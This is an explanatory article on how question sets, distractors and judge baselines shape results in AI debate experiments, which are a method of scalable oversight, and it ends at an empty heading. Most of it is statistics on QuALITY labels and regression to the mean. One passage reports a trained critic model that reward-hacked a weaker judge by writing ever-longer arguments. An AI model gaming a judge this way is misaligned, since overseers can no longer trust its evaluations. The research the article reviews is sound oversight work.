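# Choosing questions and wrong answers for AI debate experiments

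## How a debate experiment uses a question set

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking their work. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer to accept. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train such systems. Each system would be rewarded for winning, which would give it a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues left later experiments to test whether the claim holds in any particular setting.

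Debate is meant for questions whose answers the judge cannot check, but if nobody can check an answer, nobody can score the judge either. Julian Michael, who has worked on several debate experiments, describes the usual solution in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Experimenters give a non-expert judge questions that experts can answer, and see how close the method brings the judge to expert performance. Researchers call this sandwiching. A debate experiment therefore uses questions with known answers, and tests whether a judge who cannot answer them alone can do so after hearing two better-informed debaters. The result depends a good deal on which questions the experimenters choose and which wrong answers they put beside the right ones.

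### The two sides, the single adviser and the naive judge

In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one. Most experiments assign the answers instead. The honest side is the debater assigned the right answer, and the dishonest side is the debater assigned the wrong one. These names describe only the assignment, since a debater on the honest side can still say something false. The debaters make opening statements and usually reply to each other for a few rounds, and then the judge picks an answer. Because the experimenters assign the answers, somebody has to decide which wrong answer the dishonest side will defend.

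A score for debate means little without something to compare it with. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy, the comparison that most later work uses, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single adviser argues for one answer, which is right half of the time, and the judge can question the adviser before deciding. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday chatbot use is much like consultancy, because one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

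The consultancy score is the average of the judge's accuracy with an honest adviser and with a dishonest one. A judge who believes every adviser gets 100 percent with the honest adviser and 0 percent with the dishonest one, which averages to 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin.

The other main comparison is the naive judge, who sees the question and answer options but no arguments or source text. The term comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Other researchers call this a "blind judge" or "QA without article". Some experimenters measure this baseline in a separate run. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate. Both methods are meant to distinguish what the judge learned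 during the debate from what the judge already knew.

### Two ways to make the judge weaker

The debaters must know more than the judge, and experimenters can arrange this in two ways. In one, the hidden-text setup, the question is about a long text, such as a short story, that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. The debaters can usually show the judge short quotations, which the software checks against the text. Khan and colleagues warn that without checked quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge could not tell.

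In a visible-question setup, the judge sees everything the debaters see, and the judge's only disadvantage is being less capable. For example, two strong models might debate a chemistry or logic problem, with a weaker model or a layperson as judge.

Hiding the text makes the judge rely on the debaters, whereas a judge who can read the whole problem may ignore the arguments and work it out alone. It also allows a very capable model to serve as judge, because the gap between judge and debaters comes from the missing text. But this gap is artificial. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argue in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that future AI systems will probably surpass people in reasoning and other skills as well as in information, and that experiments should reflect this. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*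 that some of the gain in hidden-text experiments may come from debaters fetching evidence for the judge, without improving the judge's ability to check a claim.

### Debate's advantage, and over what

Debate's advantage is judge accuracy with debate minus judge accuracy in a comparison condition. If judges reach 85 percent accuracy with debate, 70 percent with consultancy and 50 percent as naive judges, debate's advantage is 15 percentage points over consultancy and 35 over the naive judge. Readers cannot interpret either figure without knowing which comparison it uses.

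Whether the naive judge or consultancy is the harder baseline for debate to beat depends on the setup. When the judge can't see the story, the naive judge is close to guessing, so almost any truthful information will improve accuracy. Consultancy is then the harder comparison, because the adviser can quote the story too, and Khan and colleagues recommend it. When the judge can see the story but is less able, they recommend comparing debate with the judge's own best unaided performance.

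Kenton and colleagues are wary of relying on consultancy. They think it is probably easy to beat, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half of the time, and they would count a clear win over the naive judge as much stronger evidence. Elasky and colleagues make the related complaint that an adviser forced to defend an answer it would never have given may do it badly, which distorts the comparison, so they have each adviser defend the answer it produced.

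Some versions of consultancy are also tougher for debate to beat. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) added one called double consultancy, in which the judge hears an adviser for each answer but the advisers never respond to each other. This closed most of the gap with debate, so anyone claiming that debate beats consultancy needs to specify which version they mean.

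### Four choices before the first debate

By the time a debater writes a word, the experimenters have already made these decisions, usually in this order:

1. **The source.** They pick a dataset, which settles the subject, whether there is a text to hide, and how far anyone can trust the marked answers. Good sources are scarce. When Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks, they found that most were either saturated, meaning that models already scored near the top, or unreliable in their marking.
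2. **The filter on questions.** Few experimenters use every question. Many keep a hard subset, the questions that some group of people or models tended to fail. The reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY, for instance, records how people did with only 45 seconds per question. Experimenters may also drop questions that careful readers found ambiguous.
3. **The cut from four options to two.** Many datasets offer one right answer and three distractors, or wrong options, and a two-sided debate has room for only one of the three. Michael and colleagues, like Khan and colleagues, took the best distractor, the one that annotators rated most tempting. Kenton and colleagues generally took a wrong option at random.
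4. **The judge.** This may be a person or a model, ignorant of the text or simply less able than the debaters.

Cutting the options from four to two also raises the guessing baseline from 25 to 50 percent and halves the number of arguments a judge hears. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, guessed that keeping all four would lower judges' scores but widen their lead over some comparison scores, since four arguments probably reveal more of the text than two.

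### One invented question

Imagine a story about Oda, who runs a weather station on a distant moon, and the question "Why does Oda hide the radio before the supply ship lands?" The dataset offers four answers:

- Oda fears that the crew will hear the recordings on it (the marked answer).
- Oda hopes the crew will hand over a newer one.
- The radio belongs to the ship's captain.
- The radio is hungry.

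Suppose a hundred people who have never read the story answer the question, and 40 choose the recordings, 40 the newer radio, 15 the captain and 5 the hungry radio.

Suppose the experimenter cuts the options to two, and people keep choosing between the remaining answers in the same proportions. If the newer radio stays in as the wrong answer, the two options are equally popular and naive judges score 50 percent. If the captain stays in instead, 40 out of every 55 judges are right, or 73 percent. With the hungry radio, it is 40 out of 45, or 89 percent. Drawing the wrong option at random gives an average of about 71 percent. The choice of wrong answer can therefore change the naive score by 39 points, even when the story, question and judges stay the same.

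The naive judge's score limits how much improvement debate can show. If the naive judge scores 50 on a set of 100 questions and debate leads it to correct half of its mistakes, accuracy rises to 75, a gain of 25 points. If the naive judge scores 90 on another 100 questions, correcting half of the mistakes raises accuracy to 95, a gain of only 5 points. This is called a ceiling effect, where scores start so close to the maximum that a real improvement produces only a small gain. A small gain is also harder to distinguish from luck. With 100 independent judgments in each condition, the 25-point gain is nearly four times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), while the 5-point gain is only about one and a third times its own. Khan and colleagues looked for harder questions to avoid this effect, because the judge alone had scored above 70 percent on every dataset without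 hidden text that they had tried.

They also use a measure that allows for the available room. It divides debate's advantage over the naive judge by the gap between the naive judge and an expert judge, who has the full text:

(debate − naive) ÷ (expert − naive)

If the expert scores 100, the measure is one half in both examples above. But the measure is unstable when the gap between the naive judge and the expert is small. If the naive judge scores 90 and the expert scores 95, one changed judgment out of 100 moves the result by 20 percentage points.

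Filtering out easy questions is the obvious remedy for a ceiling, but filtering alone can change debate's measured advantage over the naive judge. Suppose half of a dataset is easy, with a naive score of 95 and a debate score of 97, and the other half is hard, with scores of 50 and 80. Debate's advantage is 16 points on the whole dataset and 30 points on the hard half. Both figures are correct, but they describe different sets of questions.

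A filter can also make debate look more helpful than it is. If it leaves only questions that mislead people, so that the naive judge scores 35%, a judge who ignores the debate and tosses a coin will score about 50% and appear to have gained 15 points. If the filter keeps questions because a judge failed them once, part of any later gain may be regression to the mean, the tendency of items picked for extreme scores to score closer to average the next time.

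The table follows 100 questions like Oda's through two more kinds of trouble. All the numbers are invented.

| Questions | Naive judge | Consultancy | Debate | Advantage over naive judge | Advantage over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting wrong option | 50 | 70 | 85 | 35 | 15 |
| Absurd wrong option | 89 | 95 | 97 | 8 | 2 |
| Tempting wrong option, with the wrong answer marked on 10 questions | 50 | 66 | 78 | 28 | 12 |

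In the second row every protocol scores high, because no adviser can make a strong case for the hungry radio. The high consultancy score is a warning against reading the 97 as a success for debate. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* used consultancy partly as a check on the experiment itself. If a dishonest adviser cannot fool the judge, the experiment lacks the danger that debate is meant to guard against.

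A debater assigned an indefensible answer may also concede, openly or by implication, that the answer is wrong. Khan and colleagues point out that if the dishonest debater always conceded, judge accuracy would reach 100 percent but the protocol would be useless. The judge would be relying on a confession, which nobody could expect from a system trying to deceive.

The third row is about errors in the dataset. Suppose the story makes it clear that Oda wanted a newer radio, but the question writer marked the wrong option as correct. A good debate will lead the judge to the newer radio, and the experimenters will record a failure. With 10 such questions in 100, a debate that always led to the truth would score 90. If a share *e* of the questions has the two answers swapped, and a judge finds the true answer with probability *t*, the recorded accuracy is *t*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *t*)*e*. The recorded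 difference between two protocols is therefore the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. If 10 percent of the questions have swapped answers, every advantage shrinks by a fifth, provided that the swaps are no more common on questions that one protocol handles well.

Choosing the best distractor may make such swaps more likely, since careful readers who disagree with the marked answer will tend to favour the same rival. Michael and colleagues addressed this problem by telling debaters and judges how the dataset was made and rewarding judges for picking the marked answer. But a debate can then turn into an argument over what the question writer intended.

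The last choice is the judge, and it can undo the others. A person who has never heard of Oda scores 50% when the wrong answer is the newer radio. A language model trained on the story might score 85% without seeing any arguments, which leaves debate at most 15 points to add. Khan and colleagues ran their naive judge partly to catch such contamination.

In a visible-question setup, a judge nearly as able as the debaters has little need of them, and a much weaker judge may be unable to follow what they say. The right gap in ability is hard to know in advance, so Kenton and colleagues ran the same debates with judge models of several strengths.

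## QuALITY: how reading questions come to be labelled hard

The best-known hidden-text debate experiments take their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long English texts. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) introduced the dataset in a paper of the same name to test whether language models could understand a whole document, at a time when most models could take in only a few hundred words. The texts run from about 1,500 to 6,000 words. Three quarters of them are stories, mostly science fiction, from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The rest are articles from *Slate* magazine and other non-fiction.

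### Paying writers for difficult questions

Pang and colleagues hired 22 freelance writers, most of whom had a degree or work experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each text in full, and each wrote 10 questions about it, with four answer options per question.

Writers earned $12.50 per text, plus $1.20 for each question that met three conditions. Most readers with unlimited time had to choose the writer's answer, most of them had to call the question clear, and most readers with limited time had to get it wrong. On average, 4.2 questions out of 10 earned the bonus. Between rounds, writers received feedback that included the wrong option readers had found most tempting.

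This bonus helps explain why the questions suit debate. It rewarded writers for wrong options that a hurried reader would believe, which are the kind a dishonest debater needs. Writers lost the bonus if careful readers rejected their answer, so they also had a reason to keep the right answer defensible.

Pang and colleagues tested their questions on people in a hurry. A more common method at the time was to ask writers for questions that fool a particular AI model, but the models of 2021 did so badly on long texts that writers would have learned little from their failures. Pang and colleagues also shared a worry, set out by Bowman and Dahl (2021) in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, that questions chosen to fool one model make a poor test of others.

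### Timed readers

The timed and untimed readers came from one pool of 45 online workers who had passed a reading test. Five timed readers answered each question. A timed reader first saw the question and the four options without the text, and could study them for as long as they liked. The reader then pressed a button to bring up the text and had 40 seconds to skim it or search for keywords. After the text vanished, the reader had 5 more seconds to choose an answer. Each right answer earned 20 cents, and a blank counted as wrong.

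To check that people were trying, the researchers mixed in questions of their own that a quick search could answer. Timed readers got 83.8 percent of these right, compared with 48.2 percent of the writers' questions. With practice, their accuracy on the writers' questions rose from 39.5 percent in the first round to 58.4 percent in the last, so the same question would probably have had a better chance of counting as hard early in the project than late.

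### Untimed readers

Three untimed readers answered each question in the training part of the dataset, and five answered each question in the development and test parts. An untimed reader read the text carefully and then answered all 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes. After each answer came three evaluation questions:

1. Is the question answerable and unambiguous? The reader could say that one option was the most correct, that two or more were equally correct, or that the question was unclear or unrelated to the text.
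2. How much of the text does a person need to answer it? The choices were a sentence or two, a long paragraph or two, at least a third of the text, and most or all of it. The data files code these from 1 to 4.
3. Which of the options that the reader did not choose was the best distractor? Pang and colleagues explain in their notes to the data files that this means an answer you might be "tempted to select if you hadn't read the text very closely".

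The marked answer is chosen by majority vote among the untimed readers and the writer, but the writer's vote could not break a tie. It differs from the writer's answer on about 4 percent of questions. Pang and colleagues then dropped every question that had no majority answer or that most untimed readers found unclear, which left 6,737 of 7,620 questions.

### The rule for the hard subset

A question belongs to the hard subset if most of its five timed readers got it wrong. Almost exactly half of the questions in the dataset qualify, but the share depends on the kind of text.

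| Source | Questions | Hard questions | Share hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg stories | 5,038 | 2,757 | 54.7% |
| *Slate* articles | 1,156 | 461 | 40.0% |
| Other non-fiction | 543 | 142 | 26.2% |
| All | 6,737 | 3,360 | 49.9% |

A judge is unlikely to know anything about an invented world, so experimenters may want to use only the Gutenberg stories. That still leaves them 82 percent of the hard questions.

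Five readers is a small sample, so some questions must be in the hard subset by chance, and five new readers would do better on them.

### Hard to find is not the same as hard to judge

A "hard" label means that people could not find the answer in 45 seconds of searching, whereas a debate judge has to decide which debater to believe.

One of the dataset's questions asks how many caves two characters had travelled through before their crash, and the options are thirty, thirty-seven, forty and forty-seven. A timed reader who doesn't know which word to search for may well miss the number, but if the story gives it, an honest debater can settle the question with one quotation. If anything, questions that ask for a quantity were labelled hard slightly more often than others (75 out of 126), although they look like some of the easiest to settle with evidence.

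Other questions, such as "How do you think Meredith feels about the rest of the crew?", call for interpretation, and both sides of a debate could probably find lines that seem to support them. When Pang and colleagues sorted 500 questions by the kind of reasoning required, they put 76 of the 251 hard ones and 63 of the 249 easy ones under symbolism or interpretation. So the hard label does little to separate interpretive questions from the rest.

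The untimed readers' ratings also suggest that many hard questions may have a short decisive passage that is just difficult to find. Readers said that a sentence or two of context was enough in 18.7 percent of ratings on hard questions, compared with 26.1 percent on easy questions. This is why Michael and colleagues, and later Khan and colleagues, added filters based on the context rating when they chose questions for their debates.

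The label also depends partly on how easy the answer is to guess. Pang and colleagues trained a model on such questions and tested it without the text. It chose the right option 43.3 percent of the time on the full test set and 38.2 percent on the hard part, where random guessing would give 25 percent. Some answers can evidently be guessed from clues in the wording, and timed readers could use the same clues. Removing the easy questions removes some of these clues, which helps experimenters who want naive judges to score low.

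But a hard question need not have a tempting wrong answer. If all five timed readers picked at random among the four options, there would be about a 90 percent chance that at least three were wrong and the question counted as hard. An experimenter who needs one strong wrong answer for the dishonest side has to look at which options the timed readers picked, or at the untimed readers' votes for best distractor. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used both in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*.

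### Why the hard subset collects bad questions

To estimate how well people do with the full text, Pang and colleagues gave 367 of the finished questions to new readers, three per question, and took the majority answer. It matched the marked answer on 89.1 percent of the 165 hard questions and 97.0 percent of the 202 easy ones, which leaves about 18 hard mismatches and 6 easy ones. There are few mismatches, but the gap between the percentages is nearly three times its standard error if the questions are treated as independent.

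A mismatch can mean that the new readers made a mistake, that the marked answer is wrong, or that the text supports more than one answer. The 89.1 percent therefore does not measure how many marked answers are correct. Hard questions are probably harder for careful readers too, which would explain some of the gap. The filter may explain the rest.

In Oda's question, the recordings could be wrongly marked as the answer if most untimed readers made the same mistake as the writer. A timed reader who finds the right paragraph would then choose the newer radio and be scored as wrong. If three of the five timed readers do this, their correct answers put the question in the hard subset. An ambiguous question can end up there in a similar way, because readers who choose the other reasonable answer are also scored as wrong.

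Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, took four other language datasets and removed the questions that were easy for a chosen AI model. The remaining sets contained a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed. *SABRE* (2026), which describes a way of building tests for models that read images, uses a similar filter. It requires a person to check every question the filter keeps, because the model may have answered wrongly only because the question is ambiguous or the reference answer is wrong.

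Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that other researchers have since relabelled by hand. About 11 percent of the original labels in its validation set were wrong. Among the images that all 66 of Guo's image classifiers got "wrong", the figure was 61 percent. Guo relates the two with a short formula:

θ = π × c ÷ f

Here π is the share of all items that are wrongly labelled, f is the share of all items that pass the filter, c is the share of wrongly labelled items that pass it, and θ is the share of items that pass it that are wrongly labelled.

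QuALITY's hard subset keeps half of the questions, so f in the formula is about 0.5. Since c cannot exceed 1, the hard label can at most double the rate of wrong answers. In the sample of 367, the mismatch rate was 6.5 percent overall and 10.9 percent on hard questions, about 1.7 times as high. A filter that kept only a tenth of the questions could raise the error rate tenfold, but only if nearly all the bad questions passed.

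QuALITY has some protection against wrong labels, because every question also had to satisfy most of its untimed readers. Such checks can work. For ImageNet-A, another set of images that a classifier had got wrong, people picked out the clear ones afterwards, and Guo estimates that about 10 percent of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

But readers often can't tell that a question is ambiguous. Bowman and Dahl separate careless mistakes and unclear questions from cases where people reasonably interpret the same words differently. Their example is whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies that Ed ate a sandwich. Most Americans would say no, a few would insist on yes, and both groups might miss the ambiguity. Something similar may have happened in the sample of 367, where the new readers called 98.5 percent of the questions clear, yet their majority answer differed from the marked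 one on 6.5 percent.

Some bad questions pass even a strict check. Michael and colleagues kept only hard questions on which every untimed reader had chosen the marked answer. After each debate, they asked the debaters, who had read the story, whether that answer was correct. The debaters rated it as fully arguable 10 percent of the time and as probably or definitely wrong another 3 percent. Counting each arguable case as a coin toss, Michael and colleagues estimated that a judge could expect at most about 92.5 percent accuracy. The true limit may be higher, because a debater can sometimes guess which answer the writer intended. Bad questions also contributed to 13 percent of the judges' mistakes in debates between people.

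Models that read the text without a 45-second limit also score lower on the hard questions. On the *QuALITY* site of nyu-mll, the New York University group that maintains the dataset, the leaderboard's top system as of the last update in September 2024 scored 83.1 percent on the whole test set and 77.3 percent on the hard part. Either real difficulty or bad questions would produce that gap.

### Disagreement about context and distractors

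Debate researchers also filter on the second and third evaluation questions, but the untimed readers agreed much less on these than on the answers. Pang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The median alpha across texts was 0.71 for the answers, 0.12 for how much context a question needs and 0.21 for the best distractor.

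Part of the reason may be that readers were not paid to agree on these two judgments, since the 50-cent bonus depended only on the answer and the question about ambiguity. Both judgments are also subjective, and a reader had 80 items to complete for each text. Pang and colleagues used the ratings only as feedback for the writers, but debate researchers later used them to decide which questions to keep.

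Averaging ratings from three to five readers reduces the noise but does not remove it. If we treat alpha (α) as the correlation between two readers' ratings, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* readers as *k*α ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)α), where 1 means no noise. For the context rating, reliability is about 0.29 with three readers and 0.41 with five. Reaching 0.8 would take about 29 readers.

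A filter on the context rating will therefore discard some questions that need a lot of context and keep some that can be answered from one sentence. Khan and colleagues, for example, required an average rating of at least 1.5, which a question rated by three readers can reach even if two of them said that a sentence or two was enough. This noise does not obviously favour debate or consultancy, but it makes the questions in the experiment closer to ordinary hard questions than one would expect from the filter.

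It is easy to read too much into a majority of the distractor votes. If three readers each picked one of the three wrong options at random, two or more would agree 78 percent of the time, and the question would appear to have a best distractor. With five readers picking at random, one option would win more than half of the votes 63 percent of the time. The real votes agree more often than random ones would, but not by a wide margin. If chance agreement is one in three, an alpha of 0.21 means that two readers name the same option about 47 percent of the time.

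Some of this disagreement is harmless. When two wrong options are equally tempting, readers will split between them, and either would give the dishonest side a reasonable case. On other questions, the vote will have missed the most tempting wrong option, and a high score from naive judges can be a sign of this.

QuALITY asked readers to pick the best distractor from the options they had not chosen, so a reader who got the question wrong could vote for the answer marked correct. Anyone counting the votes has to exclude those votes, or keep only questions that every untimed reader answered correctly.

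## What happens when questions are kept because a judge failed them

An experimenter can find hard questions quickly by having a judge answer the whole dataset without debate and keeping the questions the judge gets wrong. QuALITY's hard subset comes from a milder version of this method, a vote among five timed readers. GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, includes only those that most non-experts failed.

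Keeping only the questions a judge failed produces a harder set. But a judge can also miss a question through bad luck, so its score on those questions understates its ability. The filter also removes every question the judge got right, and those are the only ones on which a debate could have misled it.

### Why a second run scores higher

A student with an extremely high midterm score will usually do a little worse on the final exam. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* explains that this happens because part of the midterm score was luck that is unlikely to recur, not because the student has become less able. Similarly, when questions are kept because a judge failed them, the judge will usually do a little better on them the second time, because some of the failures were bad luck.

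The usual model treats each observed score as a true score plus an error. For a question, the true score is the share of attempts on which the judge would be right if it tried the question very many times, and the error is the luck of a particular attempt. Lee, Berry and Shanks (2024), in *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes*, give the standard definition of reliability, which is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores:

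reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

If the errors on two runs are independent, the runs have only the true scores in common, so the covariance between old and new scores equals the variance of the true scores. The best straight line for predicting a new score from an old one has a slope equal to that covariance divided by the variance of the old scores. This is the reliability. The line also passes through the group mean on both runs, which gives:

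expected new score = group mean + reliability × (old score − group mean)

If the reliability is 1, every question gets the same score again, and if it is 0, every question's expected new score is the group mean, regardless of its old score.

Suppose a naive judge answers 1,000 two-option questions. It is right 90 percent of the time on 500 of them and guesses on the other 500, so it is right 50 percent of the time on those. The experimenter runs the judge once and keeps only the questions it gets wrong. The judge should miss 50 of the first 500 questions and 250 of the others, which leaves 300 questions with a recorded score of 0 percent.

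Now the same judge answers those 300 questions again, still with no debate. It should get 45 of the 50 right and 125 of the 250, or 170 out of 300, which is about 57 percent. The formula gives the same result. The group mean is 0.70, the true scores have a variance of 0.04, and single right-or-wrong answers have a total variance of 0.21, so the reliability is about 0.19. The expected new score is 0.70 + 0.19 × (0 − 0.70), or about 0.57.

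A debate that the judge ignored would therefore seem to have gained 57 points over the recorded baseline. If a useful debate brought the judge to 70 percent, its real advantage over the naive judge would be 13 points, but its apparent advantage over the recorded baseline would be 70.

Keeping only the questions that the judge misses twice in a row doesn't fix this. About 130 questions would remain, and the judge would have guessed on nearly all of them. It would score about 52 percent on its next attempt, but its recorded score would still be 0.

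Psychologists face the same problem when they study unconscious perception. They often test whether people were aware of something, keep only those who scored at or below chance, and check whether those people still respond to it on another measure. In *Regressive research*, Shanks (2016) simulated 200 people whose awareness and performance scores had a correlation of 0.28. Those with awareness scores of zero or less still averaged 64 on the performance measure, compared with 101 for the whole group. Shanks argues that regression to the mean is enough to produce this apparent unconscious perception, because some people score zero on an awareness test by bad luck. An experimenter who takes one wrong answer as proof that a judge doesn't know something makes a similar mistake.

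### Five readers instead of one run

Several votes per question are more reliable than one, but with five votes, luck still has a considerable effect on which questions are kept. As another invented example, suppose five timed readers answer each question, and the questions' true success rates follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, a smooth hump between 0 and 1 centred on one half. The experimenter keeps questions that at most two readers answer correctly, as QuALITY does.

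| Correct votes out of five | Share of all questions | Score in the filtering votes | Expected score with new readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0% | 22% |
| 1 | 17.9% | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 21.4% | 40% | 44% |
| All kept questions | 50.0% | 24% | 36% |

The reliability of five votes is 5/9 in this example, so accuracy on the kept questions moves a little under halfway back to the group mean of 50 percent. About one in five of the kept questions is a question that most readers would get right.

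The spread of success rates is a guess, but the example matches QuALITY's share of hard questions and comes close to its timed readers' average score. An experimenter who used the timed votes as a baseline could therefore credit debate with about 12 points that new readers would have gained without it. Khan and colleagues avoided this by testing their own naive judges on the questions they chose.

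The same cut-off can also pick out questions of different difficulty from different sources. Lee and colleagues simulated two groups of 50,000 people, with average true scores of 60 and 40, and gave them a test with a reliability of 0.5. They then selected the people in each group who scored between 48 and 52. The selected people's true scores averaged about 55 in the stronger group and 45 in the weaker one, because scores regress towards their own group's mean.

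In QuALITY, hard questions are less common for *Slate* articles than for Gutenberg stories, so if a question from each has two correct votes, the *Slate* question is probably a little easier for new readers.

### The right answers that a debate could have spoiled

Keeping only the questions a judge failed would distort the result even if luck played no part. In a third invented example, a judge always gives the same answer to the same question and gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. Debate corrects 40 percent of its 300 wrong answers (120) and changes 15 percent of its 700 right answers to wrong ones (105), so accuracy across all 1,000 questions rises from 70 to 71.5 percent.

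If the experimenter keeps only the 300 questions that the judge got wrong, debate still corrects 120 of them, and accuracy rises from 0 to 40 percent. The experiment no longer counts the 105 answers that debate changed from right to wrong, because it leaves out every question the judge got right before the debate.

In general, if the judge alone is right on a share *a* of the questions, and debate corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its right answers, then:

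gain = *c*(1 − *a*) − *sa*

The gain is zero when *a* = *c* ÷ (*c* + *s*), which is about 73 percent in this example. If the judge scored 80 percent alone, the same debates would lower its accuracy by 4 percentage points. A filter that keeps only questions the judge failed sets *a* to zero, which makes the harm term in the formula zero as well.

Debate sometimes leads judges to abandon right answers. In one setting that Carro and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge rose from 84.85 to 90.40 percent after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26 to 78.95 percent. The fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). If the experimenters had kept only the questions that Claude Sonnet 4 first got wrong, its score would have started at zero and could not have fallen.

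Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model both as a generator, which solves a maths problem, and as a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model judged whether the final answer was correct. In early experiments with no word limit, the critic's arguments grew very long, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. On a test set containing only wrong solutions, that critic would have looked almost perfect.

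Debate can also help without doing this kind of damage. Elasky and colleagues studied five pairings of debater and judge models, and debate beat consultancy in three. In those three, judges accepted wrong solutions less often with debate, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and rejected right ones about as often as with consultancy. The experimenters could check for both errors because the judges saw right and wrong solutions.

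### Which comparisons are still fair

The 300 failed questions from the first example are still usable, but comparing a new debate score with the 0 percent from the filtering run is a mistake. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* likewise warns that when medical programmes enrol people with extreme scores and have no equivalent comparison group, regression to the mean can easily be mistaken for an effect of the programme.

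For a debate experiment, the equivalent group is a new run of the naive judge on the same questions. If the experimenter assigns judges to the two conditions at random, luck in the filtering run affects neither score. In the first example, the new naive judge and a judge who ignored the debate would both score about 57 percent, so the difference would be zero. A comparison between debate and consultancy is fair for the same reason, if both scores come from new runs.

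A fair comparison on the failed questions still applies only to those questions. In the third example, a new naive run would score 0 percent again, because the judge's answers never change, and debate would score 40. The 40-point gain is real for those 300 questions, but readers can't infer from it that the gain on the whole dataset is 1.5 points.

The protocol under which the judge failed also matters. If experimenters keep the questions on which an adviser misled the judge in consultancy, they select questions where consultancy does badly for reasons that will persist in new runs, such as a wrong answer that is unusually easy to make convincing. New runs of debate and consultancy would compare the two fairly on those questions, but the set of questions would be biased against consultancy.

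### Errors that come back on every run

An experimenter could run the judge model ten times on each question and keep only the questions it usually fails. This removes most of the questions that the model would fail only by chance. The remaining failures come mainly from stable errors, such as a false belief from the training data or a phrase the model always misreads. The same model will mostly repeat these errors when run again, so its score on the kept questions will stay low.

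A different judge won't share all of these errors. Suppose judge A always misses the same 200 questions out of 1,000. Judge B also misses 200, but only 100 of them are the same. On the questions that A failed, B scores 50 percent with no help, while A scores 0. If the experimenters take their baseline from A and use B to judge the debates, they will count those 50 points as a gain from debate. Running A more times won't fix this.

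Researchers who build tests for language models have studied this kind of selection as adversarial filtering, which removes the examples that are easy for a chosen model. *WinoGrande* (2019), a large set of common-sense reasoning problems, introduced a widely used method called AFLite, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) analysed how it works. AFLite takes a language model's numerical representations of the examples and trains many simple classifiers on them, each using a random part of the dataset. Each classifier predicts the answers to examples outside its part. AFLite removes the examples that the classifiers most often get right and repeats the process on the rest.

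Le Bras and colleagues applied the method to SNLI, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used the language model RoBERTa as the filter, and its accuracy fell from 92.6 percent on the original data to 62.6 percent after filtering. Filtering also left fewer training examples, but that explains little of the fall, since training on a random sample of about the same size gave 88.3 percent.

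Human accuracy fell too, from 88.1 to 77.8 percent. Le Bras and colleagues wanted to remove examples that models could solve through accidental clues in the wording, but they acknowledge that the filter may also have removed some that were simply easy. Phang and colleagues found that disputed examples were more common after filtering, which may explain some of the drop in human accuracy as well.

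Le Bras and colleagues also tried a simpler filter that used one model and a single pass. RoBERTa scored 72.1 percent on the examples that remained, almost 10 points higher than with the full method. They take this as evidence for using many classifiers and several rounds. The difference also fits the formula, because selection depends more on luck when each example gets only one prediction, although the repeated rounds probably explain some of the difference.

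Phang and colleagues then tested whether it matters which model does the filtering. On four datasets, they used each of 18 models in turn as the filter and tested all 18 on what remained. Stronger filters generally produced harder test sets. On MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering, and none scored above 45 percent after the strongest model filtered it.

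Filtering usually hurt the filtering model most. When Phang and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy, almost every model dropped several places on the test set it had filtered, and none rose. They had trained the tested copy separately from the copy used for filtering, so bad luck in one training run cannot explain the drop. The two copies started from the same pretrained model and evidently shared many of its errors.

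They saw signs of the same effect in ANLI, a dataset of questions that people wrote to fool particular models. In the last two rounds, the target was RoBERTa-large, which scored well below chance on the questions, while most other models scored at about chance.

Debate experiments therefore need a new baseline, but that may not be enough. If the filtering model is also the judge, its new naive score on two-option questions could still be below 50 percent, and a debate that merely confused it into guessing would then raise that score. A debater built on the same pretrained model as the judge may also share the errors that the filter selected. If so, the honest debater would have to defend an answer it would not have chosen itself.

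### Choosing questions by how well the debaters do

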